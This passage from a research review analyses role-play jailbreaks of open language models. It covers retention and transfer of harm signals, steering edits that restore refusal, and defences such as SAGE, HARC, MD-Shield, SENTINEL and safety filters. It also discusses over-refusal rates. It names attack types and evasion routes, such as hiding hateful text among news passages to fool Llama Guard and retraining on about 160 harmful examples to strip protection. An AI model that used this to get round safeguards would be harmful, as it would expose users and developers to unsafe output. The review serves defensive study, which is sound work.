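Refusal transfer = (1×2 + 0×4) / (2² + 4²) = 2/20 = 0.10

Role-play shifts every average a lot, because a prompt about a con artist differs from a plain request in many ways. But it shifts the harmful and harmless averages together, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the shift. A probe trained on plain requests lacks this correction and may react to the story itself.

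### Where the difference fades

The team compared two groups of harmful requests that the model had refused without role-play. With role-play, the model complied with the first group but still refused the second. The table gives averages over the last quarter of each model's layers.

| Benchmark | Model | Retention, refusal reversed | Retention, refusal kept | Transfer, refusal reversed | Transfer, refusal kept |
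|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| AdvBench | Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| AdvBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| AdvBench | Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |
| HarmBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| HarmBench | Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| HarmBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
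| HarmBench | Qwen3-14B | 0.88 | – | 0.09 | – |

Retention was about the same whether or not the role-play worked, so it barely helps predict whether a model will refuse a request. Transfer was roughly one and a half to three times as high when the model still refused as when the role-play worked. Qwen3-14B had no surviving refusals to score. If retention reflects recognition, then recognition doesn't predict resistance to role-play within these models, but what happens to the signal afterwards does.

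The transfer scores are low because the difference both shrinks and changes direction under role-play. The score is the difference's length relative to the plain one, multiplied by the cosine similarity between the two. On AdvBench, the difference at the start of the answer shrank to between 17% and 29% of its plain length, and its cosine similarity was 0.29 to 0.53. At the request, it kept 88% to 99% of its length, with a similarity of about 0.8. Shrinkage also better distinguishes the two groups. The difference had shrunk more where refusal was reversed in all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and role-play that contained both groups, but it had turned further from the plain direction in only 13.

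Under some role-plays, the models still refused only a few requests, so the "kept" averages are partly based on small samples. The team recalculated the scores with one shared plain difference and left out role-plays with fewer than 5, 10 or 20 remaining refusals. The gap in transfer remained, at between 0.22 and 0.45, but for Gemma only one role-play had at least 10 remaining refusals.

Some of the retention is guaranteed, because text after the request can't change the model's states at the request. A gap in transfer between the groups would appear even if the role-play had blocked refusal without changing any signal of harm, because the states just before the first word of the reply reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

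### Putting the signal back

A causal test partly addresses this. At the start of the answer, the team subtracted the role-play difference from the plain one to find the part that role-play had removed. In the example, this is (2, 4) − (1, 0) = (1, 4). Adding it to the harmful average under role-play, without changing the prompt, gives (8, 6) and restores the difference from the harmless average to (2, 4).

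With the best setting for each role-play, Llama refused every harmful request it had stopped refusing under the role-play. Gemma refused 76% to 100% of such requests, and Qwen2.5-7B refused 71% to 100%. Results for Qwen3-14B varied widely, and on AdvBench its refusal rate rose by 100 percentage points under one role-play and by 0.2 under another. These figures are optimistic because they come from the best of many layers and strengths, tested on the same requests used to derive the correction. Edits in the opposite direction made models refuse harmful requests less often when there was no role-play.

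A stricter test derived a related correction from half of the requests and tried it on the other half. Applying it at the start of the answer raised refusal from 0.6% to 78.6%, averaged over the three older models, while random changes of the same size moved refusal by about a point. Applying the same correction to the last few tokens of the request instead raised refusal by only 1.8 points, though a different correction might work there.

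The corrections also made models refuse harmless requests. One later edit moved the states at the start of the answer towards those the same prompt produces when one part of the role-play is removed. The table gives the change in refusal rate, in percentage points, on held-out AdvBench requests.

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +59.2 | +33.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +74.6 | +87.4 |
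| Qwen2.5-7B | +36.1 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +13.9 | +0.3 |

After the edit, Gemma refused 88.6% of the harmless requests. The edit made Gemma more likely to refuse in general, so its results provide little evidence about whether the edit had reconnected a signal of harm to refusal.

A follow-up with one fixed setting per model gives better evidence for a reconnection between recognition and refusal. The correction raised refusal by 42.5 points on harmful requests and 8.0 on harmless ones. When the team kept only the part of the correction that lies along each model's ordinary refusal signal, the increases were 38.3 and 3.8 points. The same push towards refusal had about ten times as much effect on harmful requests as on harmless ones in the same role-plays. The most likely explanation is that the harmful requests were already closer to a refusal, which would mean that some signal of harm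 had reached the start of the answer but was too weak to cause a refusal.

The team also looked for the components responsible in Llama under one role-play. They replaced the outputs of three attention heads, which carry information between tokens, with the same heads' outputs without the scenario. On 258 requests they had set aside, harmful answers fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.4. That small rise is weak evidence that the edit preserves usefulness, because Llama gave useful answers to just 14.3% of those harmless requests even before the edit. Further tests didn't establish what the heads do or how they affect the answer. The team also didn't show that any of these edits works through the difference that refusal transfer measures.

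Training may achieve what the edits can't. *HARC* describes a method that penalises a model when its harm signal or its refusal signal is too weak on a harmful request, and when either is active on a harmless one. The method reduced the average success rate of four attacks by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and over-refusal fell slightly below that of the original models. But it also trains the model directly on written refusals, and its penalty treats the two signals separately, so the improvement doesn't prove that a stronger link between them helped.

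### Larger models and other role-plays

The pattern isn't confined to small models. Under one of the four role-plays, Llama-3.1-70B's rate of harmful answers on AdvBench rose from 2.5% to 34.2%, and it still refused 64.8% of the requests. This leaves a large group on each side, which makes it a better-balanced comparison than most of those with the smaller models. Retention was 0.74 where the role-play drew a harmful answer and 0.78 where refusal survived, while transfer was 0.07 and 0.17. (These scores average all the layers, so they aren't comparable with the table above.)

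Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 91.5% of the same requests under the same role-play. The larger model was therefore far more resistant here, although it was less resistant than Llama-3.1-8B on Ding and colleagues' nested scenarios.

Turning on Qwen3-14B's thinking made little difference. Under role-play, it still gave harmful answers to 91.1% of AdvBench requests and 87.9% of HarmBench requests. Refusal transfer, measured before the first word of the thinking trace, was 0.07 and 0.01 respectively. The refusal signal was already weak before any reasoning that might have mentioned the harm, which fits Ri and colleagues' finding that the rest of a trace seldom changes the outcome.

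Chowdhury and colleagues wrote the four role-plays themselves, so they also tried automatically generated ones on 50 requests per model. These succeeded on 46% to 62% of the requests. Retention in the successful cases was 0.88 to 0.94, and transfer was at most 0.09.

*HARC* independently found the same thing with a well-known persona prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, successful prompts of this kind left the harm signal active but suppressed the refusal signal. PAIR, which rewrites the request, had the opposite effect. The harm signal fell below its usual level for harmless prompts and the refusal signal stayed active, but the model still complied. An attack that disguises the request as code suppressed both signals.

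PAIR prompts often use fiction too, so role-play alone doesn't determine which signal fails. The persona prompt and the role-plays in the main study all leave the request in plain words. A role-play that also rewords or hides the request may well interfere with recognition. *HARC* reports that the harm signal returned under PAIR once the model was writing the harmful answer, too late to change the response.

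Another possible explanation for the lost refusal is that refusing is part of the model's usual role as an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how close a model's internal state is to that default persona. In one conversation, a prompt cast Qwen3-32B as a broker of inside information, and the model's state began far from the default. When the researchers kept the state within its normal range, the model still took on the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. This single conversation suggests, but does not establish, that a model can play a character without losing its refusals.

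### Is the retained difference recognition?

The argument that role-play breaks the link between recognition and refusal assumes that a retained harmfulness signal shows recognition, but the signal could reflect something simpler. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the internal states of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on requests like those in their training data. The team then replaced the harmful content with harmless content but kept the grammar, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The classifiers still labelled 63% to 92% of these requests harmful, because they had mostly learned how harmful requests are phrased.

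Pairing requests of the same form largely removes that problem, because the shared phrasing cancels out in the subtraction, but alarming words remain a problem. Wang and colleagues also found that the classifiers wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contain such words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The harmful and harmless requests in a pair differ in exactly these words, and the role-play repeats them unchanged. High retention could therefore mean only that the model still detects the words. The push towards refusal worked ten times better on harmful requests, which suggests that the difference is relevant to refusal, but alarming words could also produce that result. Pairs in which the harmless request contains the alarming word would help to distinguish recognising harm from detecting alarming words.

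The score also compares averages over many requests, so a retention of 0.80 could mean a strong signal on most of them and none on the rest. Unlike a stated verdict or a thinking trace, it can't show that the model recognised the harm in a particular request it answered.

Chowdhury and colleagues didn't ask the models whether the role-play prompts were harmful. Ding and colleagues did ask the three older models about nested scenarios, and the models labelled most of them harmful. Both those verdicts and the retained difference suggest that models can recognise harm, but the two results come from different prompts. Asking the models to judge each role-play prompt would show whether they can report the harm that their internal states appear to represent.

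## Making the model judge a request before answering it

If a model can recognise the harm in a jailbreak prompt but doesn't use that ability when it answers, making it judge each request first should raise its resistance. If it can't recognise the harm, the extra step should change little. Several jailbreak defences add this step, so their results can help test the link between recognition and resistance.

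### An instruction to analyse and a rule for responding

Ding and colleagues designed SAGE, a defence that requires no training, in response to the gap between recognition and resistance in five open models. It places fixed instructions before the user's request. The first part tells the model to look for open or hidden harm in the request's content, then break the request into its component tasks and check whether an innocent-looking task contains a harmful one. The second part tells the model to refuse and explain why if it finds any harmful element, and to help if the request is completely safe. The model doesn't have to write out its analysis.

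The team compared SAGE with five other defences that leave the model's weights unchanged. One, self-examination, has the model judge whether its own reply is harmful and, if so, replaces it with a refusal. Another, goal prioritisation, tells the model to put safety before helpfulness and to write down its thoughts before answering. The table gives the average attack success rate, measured by keyword count, over seven types of jailbreak, and the score on the MMLU knowledge exam.

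| Defence | Gemma-2-9B, attacks | Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B, attacks | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B, attacks | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 69% | 67% | 72% | 57% | 75% |
| Self-examination | 25% | 50% | 29% | 66% | 7% | 59% |
| Goal prioritisation | 16% | 51% | 5% | 61% | 22% | 51% |
| SAGE | 5% | 66% | 1% | 71% | 1% | 72% |

SAGE nearly eliminated successful attacks and lowered MMLU scores by at most 3 points. Self-examination lowered them by 6 to 19 points and goal prioritisation by 11 to 24, perhaps because both methods led the models to treat ordinary exam questions as harmful. But SAGE lowered GPT-4o's engagement rating for Gemma's replies to a set of general requests from 4.79 to 3.90 out of 5.

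The keyword counts exaggerate SAGE's safety advantage over goal prioritisation. When GPT-4o rated the harm in responses from 1 to 5, Llama averaged 1.06 with SAGE and 1.33 with goal prioritisation, and Qwen averaged 1.08 and 1.17. The two defences differ more in how much of the model's ordinary ability they preserve.

SAGE also worked on DeepSeek-R1, cutting the attack success rate across four types of jailbreak from 84% to zero. R1 already reasoned before answering, so reasoning alone hadn't protected it. SAGE added instructions about what to look for and what to do about it.

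### Which part does the work

Ding and colleagues tested whether both parts of SAGE matter by removing each in turn and repeating two of the attacks, one that uses nested scenarios and one that disguises the request as computer code. The table gives the average attack success rate, with the harm score in brackets.

| Model | No defence | Response rule only | Analysis only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
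| Gemma-2-9B | 98% (4.45) | 84% (3.58) | 87% (2.05) | 0% (1.00) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% (4.78) | 28% (2.01) | 58% (2.48) | 0% (1.05) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% (4.55) | 35% (2.12) | 15% (1.72) | 2% (1.13) |

Each model did best with both the analysis and the explicit rule. The team concludes that models can't turn their judgement into safe answers without the rule, and cites Gemma's 87% as evidence. But that figure comes from the keyword count, which is misleading here. With the analysis alone, the count classed 86% of Gemma's replies to the code disguise as successful attacks, yet their average harm score was only 1.16. Most must have been harmless replies that lacked a stock refusal phrase.

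By harm score, the instruction to analyse the request helped all three models even without a rule about what to do next. For Gemma and Llama, it helped more than the rule did. This is what one would expect if the models had an ability to recognise harm that they weren't using. (The rule alone isn't a test without recognition, because a model has to look for harm before it can apply the rule.)

SAGE doesn't seem to depend on its exact wording. GPT-4o wrote two rephrasings of the instructions, and the attacks still succeeded at most 4% of the time with either one.

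### Better recognition or more caution

An instruction to run a safety check also implies that a refusal may be wanted. It could therefore raise resistance by making the model more cautious, without improving how the model uses its ability to recognise harm. Telling these effects apart requires testing harmless requests too, because d′, which measures how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, is calculated from the refusal rates for both.

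Suppose a model refuses 30% of harmful role-plays and 2% of harmless ones, so its d′ is 1.53. After someone adds a check, it refuses 95% of the harmful role-plays. If the model has only become more cautious, d′ is still 1.53 and it refuses about 55% of the harmless role-plays. If it refuses only 5% of the harmless role-plays, d′ has risen to 3.29, and the check has made the model much better at refusing only the harmful ones. The attack success rate is the same in both cases.

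Ding and colleagues tested exam questions, mathematics problems and general requests, but no harmless requests that look suspicious. This omission matters most for Llama-3.1-8B, which Hu found prone to labelling alarming but harmless requests unsafe. If SAGE makes Llama act on those labels, Llama could refuse many harmless requests without any change in its MMLU score. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mainly change how readily a model refuses, which is another reason to suspect that SAGE works partly by making models more cautious.

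### How consistently models act on their own verdicts

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave models ordinary tasks, such as translating or summarising, with a harmful text to work on. None of the prompts was a jailbreak, but even recent models often produced harmful text. GPT-5.2 did so 35.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 38.9%, averaged over nine tasks.

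The check was tested on six older models, which were asked to translate 94 hateful texts under three sets of instructions. One gave only the task, another told the model to skip any safety check, and a third told it to check the text first. Two people labelled every reply. With the check, fewer than 5% of replies from Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo were harmful. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated every text without the check and gave harmful replies to 27.7% of them with it.

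The instruction to skip the check made little difference for most of the models, which suggests that they hadn't been checking before. The exception was GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate of harmful replies rose by 23.4 points with the instruction, so it had probably been doing some checking by default.

The models acted on their own verdicts more than 93.5% of the time, refusing texts they judged harmful and going ahead with those they judged acceptable. If at most 6.5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's actions contradicted its verdicts, then it judged at least 21.2% of the texts acceptable and translated them. Failures to recognise harm would therefore account for at least three quarters of its remaining harmful replies.

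Chu and colleagues conclude that the models can tell harmful content from harmless content but don't always use this ability. This supports the possibility that a model fails to recognise harm until someone asks. In the villain scenes in MD-Trace, by contrast, models often identified the harm in their thinking traces and complied anyway. The role-play may explain the difference, because a model playing a villain has an instruction to stay in character that conflicts with its judgement that the content is harmful, while a model translating a text has no such instruction.

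The experiment leaves room for other explanations. All 94 texts were harmful, so a model that labelled everything harmful and refused everything would have had a perfect match rate. The instruction to check also told the models to think step by step, which the other two instructions didn't. And refusing to translate hateful material isn't always right, since a content moderator may need the translation.

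### Training a model to refuse what it recognises

A developer can also try to train a model to link recognising harm with refusing. The method in *HARC* strengthens both the harm signal and the refusal signal on harmful requests. It does this at the end of the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the reply, because some jailbreaks hide the harm until the model starts writing.

The paper compares each model with a version trained in the ordinary way on the same requests and refusals. The table gives the average success rate of four attacks and the share of harmless but alarming-sounding XSTest requests that were refused. The d′ values calculated from these two figures are rough, because the calculation counts every failed attack as a refusal and compares jailbreak prompts with harmless requests that have no jailbreak around them.

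| Model | Version | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 1.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 1.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary refusal training | 25.7% | 33.9% | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 3.06 |

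Ordinary refusal training made Qwen more cautious but hardly changed how well it told harmful requests from harmless ones. HARC made both models much better at this, and their average scores on general tasks stayed about the same. RepBend, a rival method, made Qwen extremely cautious. It cut attack success to 1.9%, but the model then refused every harmless request on XSTest.

HARC's advantage may not come entirely from the two signals. The method also penalises the model for drifting from its original answers to harmless requests, which the ordinary training did not do. That penalty alone could explain much of the difference in over-refusal. On a second over-refusal test, Llama's rate rose from 7.4% to 8.1%.

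The results for individual attacks are better evidence that recognition matters. In Llama, HARC cut the success rate of persuasion from 65.5% to 1.0% and of nested fiction from 24.5% to 1.0%, but it cut that of the code disguise only from 35.0% to 29.0%. The code disguise had suppressed both the harm signal and the refusal signal in the original model, and *HARC* attributes the weak result to the training having almost no signal to amplify. Strengthening the link between recognising harm and refusing can't help much when the model hasn't recognised the harm.

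### Refusing without leaving the role

When a model refuses a role-play request, it often abandons the character, which spoils the role-play for harmless users too. Qin and colleagues designed their defence, MD-Shield, to let a model refuse in character. They took successful role-play jailbreaks and had GPT-4 rewrite the thinking trace and the answer. In the new trace, the character is tempted to comply, checks whether the request could do harm in the real world, and decides that staying in character doesn't require complying. In the new answer, the character refuses for reasons it might plausibly have. For example, an assassin asked to write a defamatory letter scorns slander and suggests confronting the person with evidence.

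The team trained Qwen3-8B on 180 of these examples, mixed with ordinary role-play. They compared the trained model with two models trained on general safety reasoning, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1, and with SafePath, which starts the thinking trace with a short cue to consider safety. The table gives attack success rates, with role fidelity (on a scale from 0 to 1) in brackets.

| Defence | MD-Trace, new requests | MD-Trace, new characters | Role-play prompts from SORRY-Bench |
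|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% (0.95) | 7.8% (0.97) | 6.6% (0.92) |
| SafePath | 33.0% (0.98) | 8.9% (0.99) | 8.7% (0.91) |
| STAR-1 | 10.9% (0.96) | 3.3% (0.96) | 2.7% (0.43) |
| RealSafe-R1 | 5.0% (0.93) | 3.3% (0.94) | 5.2% (0.70) |
| MD-Shield | 8.6% (0.98) | 4.4% (0.94) | 2.3% (0.91) |

MD-Shield made the model safer without much loss of role-play quality. Its clearest advantage is on SORRY-Bench, an outside benchmark, where STAR-1 resisted about as well but mostly stopped playing the character. On MD-Trace itself, all the defences kept high role-play fidelity, and RealSafe-R1 resisted better than MD-Shield. The improvement on new characters is uncertain because it amounts to roughly three cases, with 16 characters and about five requests for each.

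SafePath's cue prompts the model to think about safety, yet more attacks succeeded with the cue than without it. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction to spot and reject excuses for complying cut attack success only from 44.3% to 35.5%. Prompts of this kind seem to do much less against these role-plays than SAGE did against nested scenarios, possibly because the models often already recognise the harm in a role-play, so a reminder to look for it adds little.

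MD-Shield's training was meant to teach the model to distinguish harmless fiction, such as a spell in a fantasy story, from requests that could cause real harm, so that it would still write the fiction. But Qin and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, so attacks may have succeeded less often partly because the model became more likely to refuse any request. They also didn't train a version on the same refusals without the new reasoning, so we can't tell whether rejecting the excuse contributes anything.

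### Checking the reply as the model writes it

Some jailbreaks hide the harm in the request, but the reply has to contain it, so a check on the reply can work where a check on the request fails. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* that jailbroken models sometimes add a warning after the harmful content. Their defence tests for this recognition of harm while the reply is still being generated. At a random fifth of the steps, it adds the opening words of a disclaimer and measures the probability that a lightly retrained copy of the model gives to "illegal and unethical" as the next words. If the probability is high enough, the defence stops the reply.

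Averaged over seven attacks, Qwen2.5-7B resisted 31.0% of jailbreak prompts with no defence, 80.1% when it judged its own reply, and 95.1% with the new method. The corresponding figures for Mistral-7B were 12.3%, 93.6% and 98.2%. Mistral therefore has very weak resistance without a defence but is good at judging its own harmful replies. Harmful and harmless replies were also easier to tell apart while the model was writing them than after it had finished. This fits the finding in *HARC* that the harm signal can return once a model has begun a harmful answer.

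*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SENTINEL, a defence that compares the prompt with the reply as it forms. The passages that match in meaning are likely to contain the real request, so SENTINEL keeps them and removes much of the surrounding story. It then scores what remains along the model's refusal direction. The team set the threshold so that about 2.5% of ordinary harmless prompts should cross it. Attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time, even on a weakly trained Mistral model. SENTINEL also refused fewer borderline harmless questions than other defences that stopped a similar share of attacks, so caution is a less likely explanation for its results.

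### Leaving the judgement to a separate filter

A developer can leave the answering model unchanged and use a separate system to recognise harmful content. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested six filters that screen prompts and, in most cases, replies. They used ten types of attack, 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless requests on matching topics, such as a request for a history of bomb technology. Nearly every type of attack could be detected by at least one filter.

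The best filters recognised harmful prompts that the answering model had complied with. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 76% of the nested scenarios, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, flagged 97% of the same prompts. 1% of the attempts passed o3's checks on both the prompt and the reply. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 29% of the prompts and let 39% of the attempts through both checks.

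A filter can again reach a high detection rate just by flagging too much. PromptGuard, a filter from Meta, caught almost every jailbreak, but it also flagged every plain harmless request. The false alarm rate was 14% for o3 and 6% for LlamaGuard. Even these rates may be too low, because none of the harmless requests was inside a role-play or other wrapper. A filter that reacts to the wrapper would look accurate in this test but still block harmless fiction.

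Xin and colleagues also report that Llama 2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B resisted most attacks, but that the attacks that succeeded were harder to detect. This would make sense if these models had already refused the prompts whose harm was easy to recognise. A filter would then add less protection than one would expect from its overall miss rate. Suppose a model fails on 10% of jailbreak prompts and a filter misses 5% of them. If the failures are unrelated, 0.5% of prompts get past both, but 5% do if the filter misses only prompts that the model also fails on.

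The evidence for this finding is thin. The pass rates for the Llama models include failed attacks, and a reply filter has nothing to flag in a refusal. A resistant model can have a high pass rate even if no dangerous replies get through. The paper's main results exclude failed attacks only for Mistral-7B, which is one of the less resistant models.

### Attackers who adapt to the check

Most of these tests used attacks that researchers had designed against models without the defence. Once attackers know that a model judges requests first, they can look for prompts that it misjudges. Ding and colleagues didn't test SAGE against such attackers, and *HARC* leaves that test to future research. MD-Shield resisted kinds of attack that weren't in its training data, which is a weaker test. Chen and colleagues tried attacks on the step in which SENTINEL extracts the real request, and report that the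 defence withstood them.

A simple change to the input can defeat a filter. When Chu and colleagues placed each hateful text among harmless news passages, GPT-5.2's rate of harmful translations with Llama Guard 2 as the filter rose from zero to 95.7%. The rate fell to 17.0% when the filter checked the input in shorter pieces. OpenAI's moderation service was much harder to evade. With it, the rate was at most 5.3% for any model, even when the service checked the whole input at once.

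Anyone running an open model can leave out SAGE or a filter, so an attacker doesn't need to evade them. A defence trained into the model remains in the weights, but the attacker can retrain those too. *HARC* reports that retraining on about 160 harmful examples was enough to break its protection.
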